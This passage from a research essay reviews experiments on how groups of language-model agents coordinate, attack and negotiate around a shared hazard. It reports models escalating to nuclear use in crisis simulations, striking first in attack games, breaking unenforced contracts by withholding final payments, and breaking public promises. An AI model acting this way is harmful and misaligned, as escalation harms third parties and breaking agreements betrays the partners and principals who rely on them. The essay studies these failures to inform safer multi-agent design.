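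An agent can allow for the curse without talking to anyone. If it expects each of the other five to close the main on their own alarms, its decision matters only when none of them has had one. With only one alarm among six meters, the chance of contamination is about 1 percent, so the agent should leave the main open. But if all six agents reasoned this way, nobody would ever close it. This is the opposite failure, which the volunteer's dilemma describes. The agents would do better to choose one of them to decide, and better still to pool their alarms.

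When agents have graded estimates of an action's value instead of a yes-or-no alarm, each can require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold for a model in which the action's true value and each agent's error both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. An agent in a group of two should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and an agent in a group of four only if it is above 1. Under their broader principle of conformity, people should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias.

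The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support this principle. The disagreement depends partly on which actions people have in mind. In the model, adding people who can act makes it more likely that somebody will, which does damage only if the action is harmful and helps if it is beneficial. A group facing a poorly understood hazard does not know whether an action would be harmful or beneficial, so a general preference for or against acting alone is little help.

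Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one agent can wrongly block a closure that would help. If each of six agents independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, at least one will block it 47 percent of the time. Copies of one model that read the same data may be less exposed to either problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a wrong closure would stay at 10 percent, but the group would gain no information from having six agents instead of one.

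### When a strong response is cheap

An agent may also impose a response on the others because it wants a stronger one than they do. Suppose any of the six could add chlorine to the main. The hospital wants a high dose and the brewery a low one, because chlorine spoils beer. If chlorine is cheap, the hospital's agent can keep adding it until it reaches the dose the hospital wants. Economists call this free-driving, and they have studied it mainly for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and might be cheap enough for one country to do alone.

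Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this with groups of six teams, each made up of two students. In each round, a team started with 150 units of money and could produce up to 15 units of a good at a cost of 4 each. Two teams wanted the group's total to be 2, two wanted 6, and two wanted 10. Every team lost 10 for each unit by which the total differed from its ideal. If g is a team's own production, G the total and G* the team's ideal total, its payoff was:

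150 − 4g − 10 × |G − G*|

The best total for the group is 6 units. Two of the six teams want a total of 10, and each gains 10 from every unit between 6 and 10, so one of them will pay the 4 to produce it. The other four teams lose 10 each, so every extra unit leaves the group 24 worse off. Theory therefore predicts a total of 10, and the groups produced 9.8 on average.

Whether a group responds too little or too much depends on how the cost of responding compares with the benefit to whoever bears it. Groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game got too little protection because it usually cost a buyer more than it returned to that buyer. Here the response benefits one team by more than it costs, so the group gets too much of it.

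In other groups, teams could also cancel units that others had produced, at the same price.

| | Best for the group | Without cancelling | With cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | 6 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Range that usually contained the total | – | 7.3 to 12.4 | −4.5 to 16.4 |
| Share of best possible payoff | 100% | 82% | 34% |

When teams could cancel, the average total was on target, but groups hit 6 in only 4 percent of rounds. The total was zero or lower in 23 percent of rounds and 15 or more in 16 percent. Theory predicted a costly stalemate, in which the extreme teams produce and cancel as much as they can and the middle teams bring the total to exactly 6. The group would still have earned about two-thirds of the best possible payoff. The teams actually spent less than predicted on producing and cancelling but lost more overall, because nobody could guess the total. Abatayo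 and colleagues think the extreme teams held back to avoid escalation, which made the total harder to predict. The difference between conditions is very large, though each condition had only six groups.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the test with 192 students in groups of three that changed every round. The groups again produced too much, though individual players were less extreme than the theory predicted. The player who wanted most usually produced less than their ideal amount, and the others produced a little instead of nothing. Giving players the power to cancel brought the total closer to the best level but wasted a lot of money. The theoretical model of Heyen et al. (2018) is somewhat more hopeful, since the power to cancel can lead countries either to a clash or to a treaty. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, in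 *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, found that paying the other side to hold back had only a modest effect, especially in larger groups.

All of these players knew what everyone wanted and what each unit would do. When a hazard is poorly understood, a faction that wants a strong response could also exaggerate the danger.

### Corrections that add up to too much

Groups can overreact even when all their members want the same thing. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied a game in which each player picks a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players cannot talk or see one another's choices. After each round, they all see the same message, such as "too high by 25". The game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds.

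Suppose six players see that their total is 30 too high. Any one of them could fix this by lowering their number by 30 if the others kept theirs the same. But if all six do so, the total falls by 180 and is now 150 too low. If they all correct in full again, it ends up 750 too high.

A reaction slope, the change in the group's total divided by the previous error, measures how strongly the whole group responds. A slope of −1 corrects the error in full, and −0.5 removes half of it. The next error is the previous one multiplied by (1 + slope). Maini and colleagues found an average slope of −0.77 for people and −1.39 for groups of language model agents. The table shows how an error of 100 would change with each of those slopes, and with six players who each correct it in full.

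| Error after | People (−0.77) | Models (−1.39) | Six full corrections (−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 23 | −39 | −500 |
| 2 rounds | 5 | 15 | 2,500 |
| 3 rounds | 1 | −6 | −12,500 |

At the models' average slope, the group overshoots the target but still reaches it, because an error grows only when the slope is below −2. The average slope therefore cannot explain why some groups of models never hit the target. Another cause is that the models kept changing their numbers. None kept one number for an entire game, whereas 19 percent of players in groups of 10 to 17 people did, which left fewer people adjusting at once.

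Overreaction becomes more dangerous when information arrives late. If the meter shows the chlorine level from one round earlier, the agents keep correcting an error they may already have fixed. With this delay, a group with a slope of −0.77 would swing back and forth but gradually settle, while a group with a slope of −1.39 would swing further each time. Correcting too little helps when agents cannot tell whether their last correction has taken effect.

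The models sometimes did better than people. In groups of two or three that saw only "too high" or "too low", people took 9.3 rounds on average and every model was faster. Learning the size of the error cut people's average to 4.3 rounds but had little consistent benefit for the models. People also got faster over successive games, while the models mostly did not. The models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. Maini and colleagues also trained another model to change its number less often by rewarding it for keeping the same number for a sensible reason. An agent trained this way might be slow to respond when the hazard changes.

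### Striking first

Most research on hostility between agents gives them an opponent from the start. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), copies of one model choose each round between "attack" and "do nothing". The game ends as soon as one attacks. An agent does best by attacking alone, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. The prompts give this ranking without numerical payoffs.

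Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four versions, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. In the basic version, two agents played without knowing the number of rounds.

| Version | Games that ended in attack | Of these, attack in the first round | Of these, only one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 98% | 48% |
| Three agents | 81% | 91% | 22% |
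| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% | 75% | 35% |
| Two agents, with public messages | 42.5% | 97% | 79% |

Part of the increase with three agents occurs because one attacker is enough to end the game, so adding an agent adds another chance of an attack, as in the unilateralist's curse. But a larger share of agents also attacked, 62 percent in the three-agent games compared with 49 percent in the basic version.

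When agents know that round ten is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If both expect this, they have no reason to hold back in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The Gemini agents wrote out this reasoning in their private notes.

Agents made fewer attacks when they could send each other messages, but the content of the messages probably wasn't the cause. Nearly all attacks came in the first round, and agents couldn't read any messages until the second. First-round attacks still fell from 51 without the message channel to 33 with it. Being told about the channel may have made the agents think more about cooperation, or they may have expected their messages to be useful later.

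Across all four versions, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in attack, compared with 33 percent of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the version with messages, but always did when it knew which round was last. Attacking is the best choice in any single round of this game, so a high attack rate does not mean that a model is malicious. In its notes, GPT-5 often described attacking as a way to avoid the worst outcome.

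### Nuclear crises

Crisis simulations give agents more ways to escalate or back down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Across 21 games, each leader announced an intention every turn and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

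Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more willing to escalate. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, whose notes described its restraint as weakness, and won six of its eight deadline games. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which could explain some of the change. Still, a model that looks safe in a test without a time limit may behave differently when it would lose by waiting.

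The simulation also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced an action with a stronger one and only the side that had chosen the action knew the change was unintended. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. The same misunderstanding could occur in the water case if a faulty command from the brewery's agent shut the hospital's valve, because the hospital's agent would see only that the valve was closed.

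Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report much calmer behavior in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios with five possible responses each. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

Repeated decisions explain part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of games. The rest must come from other factors, such as an opponent who responds, scenarios that make losing unacceptable, and descriptions of the leaders' personalities. One leader was described as unpredictable, so some of the aggression may have come from the persona.

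The benchmark also shows that a single answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Because the scenarios have no correct answers, the benchmark cannot show whether any of these rates is too high.

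### Whether instructions can reduce escalation

Worries about models escalating conflicts go back to a simulation that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Eight agents governed fictional countries for 14 days, and all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, were prone to sudden escalation. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Elbaum and Panter replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They repeated the neutral version of the simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate easily. Each action had a score, from −2 for making peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

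| Change | Reduction in average score |
|---|---|
| 50 words of advice about how conflicts escalate | 8% |
| Asking the agent to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Reducing the randomness of the model's output to nearly zero | 48% |
| Asking the agent to write down ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation is not a fixed property of a model. But they tested only one model, with ten runs of each change, and scores still rose over the 14 days. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and an agent that did nothing would have scored very well.

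This matters more when the agents face a shared hazard. An instruction to de-escalate might stop the hospital's agent from threatening the brewery, but it might also stop the agent from closing a contaminated water main. A better instruction would ask the agent to avoid harming the other parties while still basing its response to the hazard on the evidence.

Each principal also writes instructions only for its own agent. The brewery gains little from making its agent more restrained if it expects the others to take advantage, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in the open-ended games. Gentler instructions also wouldn't solve the unilateralist's curse, because there every agent already means well.

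### From a shared hazard to an enemy

The agents in the attack game and the nuclear crises faced a rival but no common danger, so the 65 percent attack rate is not an estimate of how often six agents on a water main would attack each other. These experiments are better evidence of what might happen once the agents blame or fear one another. The organisations involved in Sydney's water crisis had plenty of opportunity to blame one another. Agents may also interfere with each other without any history of blame or fear, as some of those sharing a computing budget in *Worse Together* did.

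A shared hazard gives agents a reason not to attack each other, because they need each other's help. The more likely they think the hazard is, the stronger that reason is. Suppose the brewery's agent and the hospital's agent can each lock the other out of the valve controls, and either lockout would end their cooperation. If the water is contaminated, cooperation saves the brewery $80,000, which is its $100,000 share of the harm minus its $20,000 share of the closure. Being locked out costs the brewery another $40,000, which it can avoid by locking out the hospital's agent first. Neither side gains anything else from an attack.

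Let p be the chance of contamination and f the chance that the hospital's agent will attack. If the brewery's agent attacks, it loses the benefit of cooperation, worth $80,000 × p. If it holds back, it loses that benefit and another $40,000, but only with probability f. It should therefore attack if:

40,000 × f > 80,000 × p × (1 − f)

| Chance of contamination | The brewery's agent should strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above |
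|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 90% | 64% |

An agent that is nearly sure the water is contaminated can stay peaceful even when it is very suspicious of the other side, because it has so much to lose from a fight. If it thinks the alarm is probably false, a small fear of the other side is enough to make it attack. Doubt about the hazard could therefore make a group more hostile as well as less willing to contribute to protection. Chupilkin's design could test this by adding a common danger that only peaceful agents can avert and varying how likely it is.

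## What communication, visibility and binding agreements change

An agent may strike first because it expects an attack, or keep its money because it expects the others to keep theirs. The designer of the agents' shared system can change these expectations without changing the danger by letting agents exchange messages, showing them one another's actions, having them interact repeatedly, letting them delegate decisions to a third party, or enforcing contracts between them.

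### Messages

Messages should help most when all the agents would gain from acting together but doubt that the others will join in. This is the situation in a stag hunt, where each player chooses between a small, safe reward and a joint project that offers a larger reward but fails if too few players join. Nobody has a reason to lie in this game. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study in which groups of four different models never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7 percent of the time when each agent could first send a single word.

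Free-riding is harder to prevent with non-binding messages. In a single round, an agent that gains by keeping its money gains just as much after promising to pay, so Tewolde and colleagues left such messages out of their comparison of ways to sustain cooperation. Over many rounds, a promise can matter more because the other agents can respond if an agent breaks it.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had five copies of one model play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each token an agent contributed returned 0.32 tokens to that agent and 1.6 to the group. Across six models, agents contributed something 59 percent of the time when they couldn't communicate and 92 percent when they could send public messages. With messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agents went from contributing half their tokens to contributing all of them. Only Qwen Plus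 agents still often contributed nothing, and they broke about a third of their public promises.

With private messages alone, the average was only 70 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than with no communication, falling from 55.5 to 31.5 percent, which Seyedin and colleagues attribute to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce. But in another experiment in the same paper, also with no communication, Gemini's rate was 96 percent. The 24-point drop is hard to interpret because these two runs of the same condition differ by 40 points.

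A message channel can also change behaviour before anyone reads a message, as it did in Chupilkin's attack game. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats a message's strategic content, the mere presence of text and the naming of a sender as separate possible causes. For a group facing a hazard, the main risk of adding messages is that agents stall more. Andric's negotiators exchanged proposals for 15 turns and almost never agreed.

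### Corrupted messages

Wrong messages can harm agents that rely on them. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven models in stag hunts where agents chose one after another and saw the earlier choices. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices. It showed each reversed choice to the other agents, had the same model write a reason for it, and used it to decide the outcome.

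In groups of five that needed three cooperators, the joint project succeeded 97 percent of the time when the simulator reversed one agent's choice and 12 percent when it reversed four. Most of this drop came directly from the reversals rather than from a loss of trust among the agents. If all five agents choose to cooperate and the simulator reverses four of them, only one cooperator is left. Based on the agents' original choices, 78 percent of the rounds with four reversals would have succeeded.

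The false reports had some influence. Agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when every earlier report they could see was cooperative than when none was. They may even have reacted too little. In one comparison at the highest level of corruption, the honest agents averaged 1.44 points per turn, although the safe option always gave 2 points. They were instructed to help the group reach the best outcome and were not told how many agents the simulator had corrupted.

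This experiment models a faulty valve controller more closely than a lying agent, because the simulator changed the action as well as the report. Liu and colleagues point out that isolating the effect of lies would require changing only the report. They also had no baseline of uncorrupted games with groups of five.

### Seeing what others do

If agents can see one another's actions, they have less need to trust what others say. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari varied only which agents could see one another's actions. Ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games for 20 rounds each, without messages. By default, an agent saw its own history and one fact about the group's last result. The experimenters then added links, each letting one agent see another's past actions, up to the 90 needed for everyone to see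 everyone. The study covers 1,080 runs.

The table gives the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the number game, the score is the distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Game | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Try an unknown option or keep a safe one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Pick numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
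| Stag hunt that needs all ten players | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods game | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Pay towards a hidden threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Visit a bar that is unpleasant when crowded | 192 | 125 |

In the first three games, each agent's incentives roughly match the group's interests, and more observation helped or made no clear difference. The trend in the stag hunt was not significant. The other three games tempt agents to free-ride or crowd a shared resource, and more observation lowered the group's payoff in those games.

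Ilami and Heydari explain both results by imitation. In their simplified model, an agent's next action is:

(1 − a − b) × its own last action + a × the average action of the agents it sees + b × the action that the feedback favours

A larger value of a means more copying. Copying an average would only bring contributions closer together, so something else must lower them, such as each agent's gain from keeping its tokens. Once some agents contribute less, the agents that can see them do the same. The logs support the copying part of this account. In the threshold game, an agent raised its contribution by 0.49 tokens for each extra token that the agents it could see had contributed on average, compared with 0.10 for agents it could not see.

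Of the six games, the threshold game most resembles a shared hazard. If agents split the hidden threshold equally, each contributes 80 tokens. Reaching the threshold earns each agent 40 tokens in every remaining round, so an agent recovers its share in two rounds. The rules imply a score of about 2,570 for a group that never contributes and roughly 5,500 for one that contributes everything for the first four rounds and then stops. Groups without links got a little over a third of the way from the first score to the second, compared with less than a tenth for groups in which every agent saw every other.

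The score fell to 3,057 with about 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and dropped to its lowest point with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but also helps agents coordinate to reach the threshold, and that the second effect is briefly stronger. Results varied widely between runs in the middle of this range, so the recovery may be partly due to chance.

In the discovery game, the safe option gives a reward of 10 and the unknown one gives 24, minus 8 each time an agent uses it. Everyone learns the best reward found so far. With all 90 links, groups scored 2,031 out of a possible 2,050 or so. Copying the discoverer is right in this game because every agent should keep choosing the unknown option after somebody has discovered its value. But a laboratory test of a water main needs doing only once, so agents that copied the first tester would each buy the same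 result.

The arrangement of links also affected the group's payoff. With 40 links, the worst arrangement in all three games with conflicting interests was two tight clusters joined by a bridge, which lowered the payoff by 13 to 33 percent compared with the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari think each cluster settled into its own bad habit. The same might happen with two factions whose agents mainly watch their own side, although the ten agents in this study had identical interests and no factions.

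These results all come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Ilami and Heydari accept that only tests on other models can show whether the pattern holds more widely. The same model drifted into free-riding in *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*. Imitation spreads whatever behavior is common, so a population that starts by contributing its fair share might copy that instead. Brütt's students invested more when their partners could see their effort.

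Hiding actions also has a drawback when the danger is escalation. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) proposes that agents with a restricted view overestimate how sophisticated their rivals are, and so compete harder when one side's effort makes the other want to do more. If the brewery's agent cannot see what the others do, it may therefore be less likely to copy free-riders but more likely to prepare for an attack that nobody is planning.

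### Repetition and reputation

Agents that expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish its absence. Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated play with three other mechanisms in the same four games, using the same six models. After each round of repeated play, there was an 80 percent chance of another. The table places each result on a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates). The last column shows results from a simulated population whose users switch to whichever model earns more.

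| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% | – |
| New partners each round, with their records only | 32% | – |
| Same partners each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The margins of error are wide enough that neighbouring rows could change places. Three of the four games also had only two players, so the ranking may differ for larger groups.

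Reputation did badly because the agents used the records poorly. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with a partner who had no record. Extra information about the partner's earlier partners gave no visible benefit.

Seeing a longer history of play can make agents cooperate less, even when the players stay the same. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven open-weight models in four games for up to 500 rounds in *The Memory Curse*, varying how many past rounds the agents could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the public goods game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 83 percent of the time when it saw two past rounds and 46 percent when it saw 80. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the length of the prompt was not the main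 cause. One failure to cooperate leads to retaliation, and agents with a long history continue to see both for many rounds.

Repetition should therefore reduce free-riding, but it can prolong a conflict. It is also an imperfect remedy when the hazard is shared, because the usual punishment is to stop cooperating, and an agent that stops contributing to protection exposes itself as well as the offender. If the hazard is a single event, there may be no later round in which to punish anyone.

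### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that acts for every agent that delegates its decision, following a plan that all the agents have read in advance. In Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game, each of three players starts with 1 point, and contributing it gives every player half a point. Contributing leaves a player half a point worse off than keeping the point, whatever the others do, but all three end with 1.5 points if everyone contributes. If the mediator contributes the players' points only when all three delegate, and otherwise lets those who delegated keep theirs, delegating is never worse than keeping the point oneself, and all three gain if they all delegate.

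A contract changes the payoffs directly. If each player agrees to pay 0.3 points to each of the other two for failing to contribute, a player who keeps the point gains 0.5 but pays 0.6, so contributing is the better choice even for a player who expects the others to defect. Unlike the punishments in Guzman Piedrahita's sanctioning institution, these payments don't depend on an agent later choosing to impose them.

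The agents wrote these plans and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Under 94 percent of the contracts proposed in the public goods game, no player could do better than cooperate, whatever the others did. Mediation did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism in the table can support cooperation among selfish players if future rounds are likely enough. The guarantee is slightly weaker when agents see only their partners' own records. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, because agents can always refuse to sign or delegate.

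The mediator in the example needs all three players, so any one of them can block it. On the water main, the brewery's agent could stall the group by declining to delegate. If the mediator can act for fewer players, no single player has a veto, but players then have a reason to stay out and benefit for free. A mediator can also make one large mistake that affects everyone. The safety lead in Srinivasan's teams is a milder arrangement because it makes one agent responsible without taking the decision away from the others.

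### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The games in *CoopEval* are simple enough that a good contract can be written with a few numbers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a game that made bargaining harder. Two copies of one model had to cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player had chips of only one of the two main colours. The players could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they could break those promises unless they had first negotiated a contract.

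Contracts that a program could enforce raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum, averaged over six models. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, sometimes made results worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a program-enforced one and 46 percent with one in ordinary language.

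Programmed contracts and ordinary-language contracts covered about the same number of squares, and on average neither covered quite enough to finish. Agents with programmed contracts kept trading for the rest. Agents with ordinary-language contracts made half as many offers and often refused trades, saying the contract already covered them. A group facing a hazard could likewise mistake an incomplete agreement for full protection.

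On other boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. Programmed contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. Agents often divided the obligations equally despite their unequal positions. A stronger party with nothing to gain has no reason to sign such a contract, even if it may look fair. A different contract let players transfer points, so the weaker one could trade them for help. Those deals were often lopsided, and in 39 percent of cases only one player was due to receive anything.

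Factions less exposed to a shared hazard are in a similar position to the stronger player in the board game. But that game had only two players and no hidden information, and Wyse and colleagues ran most models once per board, so it is weak evidence of how six factions that disagree about a danger would behave. In Tavoni's experiment with rich and poor players, even pledges seemed to help unequal groups, but the players also had to agree on who should pay more.

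Uncertainty makes it harder to write contracts that benefit both sides. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol acted as customer and supplier, negotiating an 11-week catering contract while ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied at random. Agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When conditions were stable, every pairing of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, but only three of nine pairings did so in one of the two most unpredictable settings.

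None of the agreed contracts specified a consequence for a shortfall, such as a deduction from the next payment. Agents added such clauses when the prompt suggested them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

Nobody enforced these contracts. Agents told to maximise their own payoff broke them in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and role, even though their partners had kept to the terms. Among customers, GPT-5.6-Sol broke them most often, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Forbidding this, or telling agents they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 3 and 13 percent. Breaches were about as common when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty was not the main reason.

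### Payments that depend on a future test

A contract could help factions that disagree about whether a hazard is real, because they can agree on what to do after each test result without agreeing on which result is likely. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested such a contract.

Return to the six organisations on the water main, with equal shares of the harm and of the cost of closure. Suppose each promises $4,000 for the test and $20,000 for closing the main if the result is positive, and that without a contract nobody would test or close anything. If the water is contaminated, each organisation also bears $10,000 of harm during the day that the test takes. An organisation that puts the chance of contamination at p expects to lose:

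- $100,000 × p without the contract
- $4,000 + ($20,000 + $10,000) × p with it

An agent should sign if $70,000 × p is more than $4,000, so the probability p must be above about 6 percent. The hospital's agent may believe p is 30 percent and the brewery's agent 10 percent, and both do better by signing. If the other five paid for the test, the brewery would gain at any probability above zero. Its agent would not need to estimate p, which makes this kind of contract attractive when the probability is unknown. If closing costs the brewery more than the others, the contract would also have to compensate it.

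A contract can deal with an unknown threshold in a similar way. In the six-player game with 13 equally likely targets, a player who alone raises the pool from 80 to 100 loses 7.5 units on average. If a contract split every total equally, the same increase would leave each player about 0.13 units better off. All six would then favour a pool of 100, the planner's choice, without knowing any more about the target.

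The conditional contract works only if the factions agree beforehand on what counts as a result. They must name the laboratory, the place and time of sampling, the level that triggers payment and the person who reads the report. After a positive result, each organisation owes $20,000. An organisation that expects the others to close the main anyway can avoid paying its share by disputing the reading. In Sydney, the operator of the suspected plant disputed the laboratory's findings.

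The contract must also limit the number of tests, because a faction that gains from delay could otherwise keep asking for more. A deadline, with a stated default if no result arrives in time, would prevent a missing report from causing an indefinite delay. Sajja and Zimmermann's customers often withheld the last payment, so the organisations should deposit the money before the laboratory opens the sample.

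## Building a test environment with a known right answer

An observer can judge whether six agents were right to sign such a contract, or to leave a water main open, only by knowing the true state of the water and what a planner would have done with the group's evidence. Both are rarely known in a real incident. The designer of a test environment can know both by having a program secretly choose the hazard's true state and by assigning a numerical value to every action the agents can take.

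### The parts of the environment

This example models the water main as a game played in rounds, with the same numbers as the one-test calculation. The hazard has a 40 percent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody responds, the group loses 240. A response costs 120 and prevents the loss. A test costs 10 and is right 80 percent of the time.

| Part | What it lets the designer observe | What goes wrong without it |
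|---|---|---|
| Hidden state: harmful, harmless or self-limiting | Whether agents weigh the danger or just react to the alarm | If every alarm is real, the most alarmed agent is always right |
| Private readings | Whether agents share and combine evidence | Nobody has anything to tell the others |
| Tests with a price | Who pays for evidence and when the group stops buying it | Over-exploration cannot happen |
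| Reversible response | Whether the group protects itself while it learns | Every protective step is drastic |
| Irreversible response | Whether the group commits itself too early | Agents can act at once and undo it later, so they have little reason to test |
| Cost of delay | Whether stalling does harm | No delay is ever too long |
| Faction payoffs | Whether conflicting interests change behaviour | Any conflict comes from the personas |
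| Message and decision rules | Who knew what, and who could have acted | An agent that kept quiet looks like one that could not speak |
| Ending | Whether the group acted in time | Agents can avoid the loss by stopping early |

The self-limiting state, which is easy to leave out, is a hazard that is real but passes without a response, such as a contaminant that the flow washes away. Suppose it does damage of 60 before it stops. A group that is certain the water is contaminated should then pay 120 for the response only if the chance that the contamination will last is more than one in three. Without this state, agents that always respond to confirmed contamination would look as if they had weighed the price of the response against the expected damage.

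Private readings should be weak enough that no agent can tell from its own reading whether the danger is real. If each agent's meter is right 60 percent of the time, an agent whose meter sounds an alarm should put the chance of harm at 50 percent. If all six meters sound, the planner puts the chance at 88 percent and responds without buying a test.

The designer can divide the losses and costs among the factions in any way without changing the planner's answer, as long as the totals stay the same. In this division, the hospital and the brewery stand to lose the same amount, but the brewery pays far more for the response.

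| Faction | Loss if nobody responds to a real hazard | Share of the response cost | Prefers responding to doing nothing if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Brewery | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Each of the other four | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Whole group | 240 | 120 | 50% |

After one alarm from a test, the chance of harm is 73 percent, and only the brewery would rather do nothing. After two alarms it is 91 percent, and even the brewery gains from responding. If the group still does nothing, the payoffs do not explain why. To make the conflict last longer, a designer can move more of the cost to the brewery.

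The decision rule matters as much as the payoffs. If any agent can order the response alone, the hospital's agent may order it when the chance of danger is 10 percent, but if all six must agree, the brewery's agent can block it until the chance reaches 90 percent. The designer should also fix who can read each message and whether agents speak before or after they act. The environment should log every reading each agent receives.

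Agents must not be able to avoid failure by stopping early. ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevented this in two of the emergencies in *HomeLoop*, a simulated house where a language model controls a robot and networked devices. The hazard keeps developing after the agent stops, so an agent that stops while a pan is heating fails when the pan catches fire. Simulated time advances only when the agent acts, so a slow internet connection doesn't look like indecision. To confirm that every task was possible, they had a scripted agent with access to the true state complete each one.

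Agents can also use a shortcut instead of working out the hazard's state. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, one model's prompt includes a warning about a "Maximum Utility Trap", described as "a consistent, verified heuristic for this environment". If the most rewarding option is always the dangerous one, an agent can avoid the danger without paying for information. The program should therefore set the hazard's state independently of anything the agents can see for free.

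### When the planner should stop testing

When only one test is available, the planner buys it and follows the result, but when there are many, it has to decide after each result whether to buy another. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2017) traces the solution to this problem to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick derived that solution from the maximisation of expected payoffs in 1949.

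For simplicity, leave out the self-limiting state, the private readings and any cost of delay. Let p be the current chance that the hazard is real, and let C(p) be the lowest cost the planner can expect from now on. The planner can stand down, respond or test, so:

C(p) = min { 240p, 120, 10 + a × C(p⁺) + (1 − a) × C(p⁻) }

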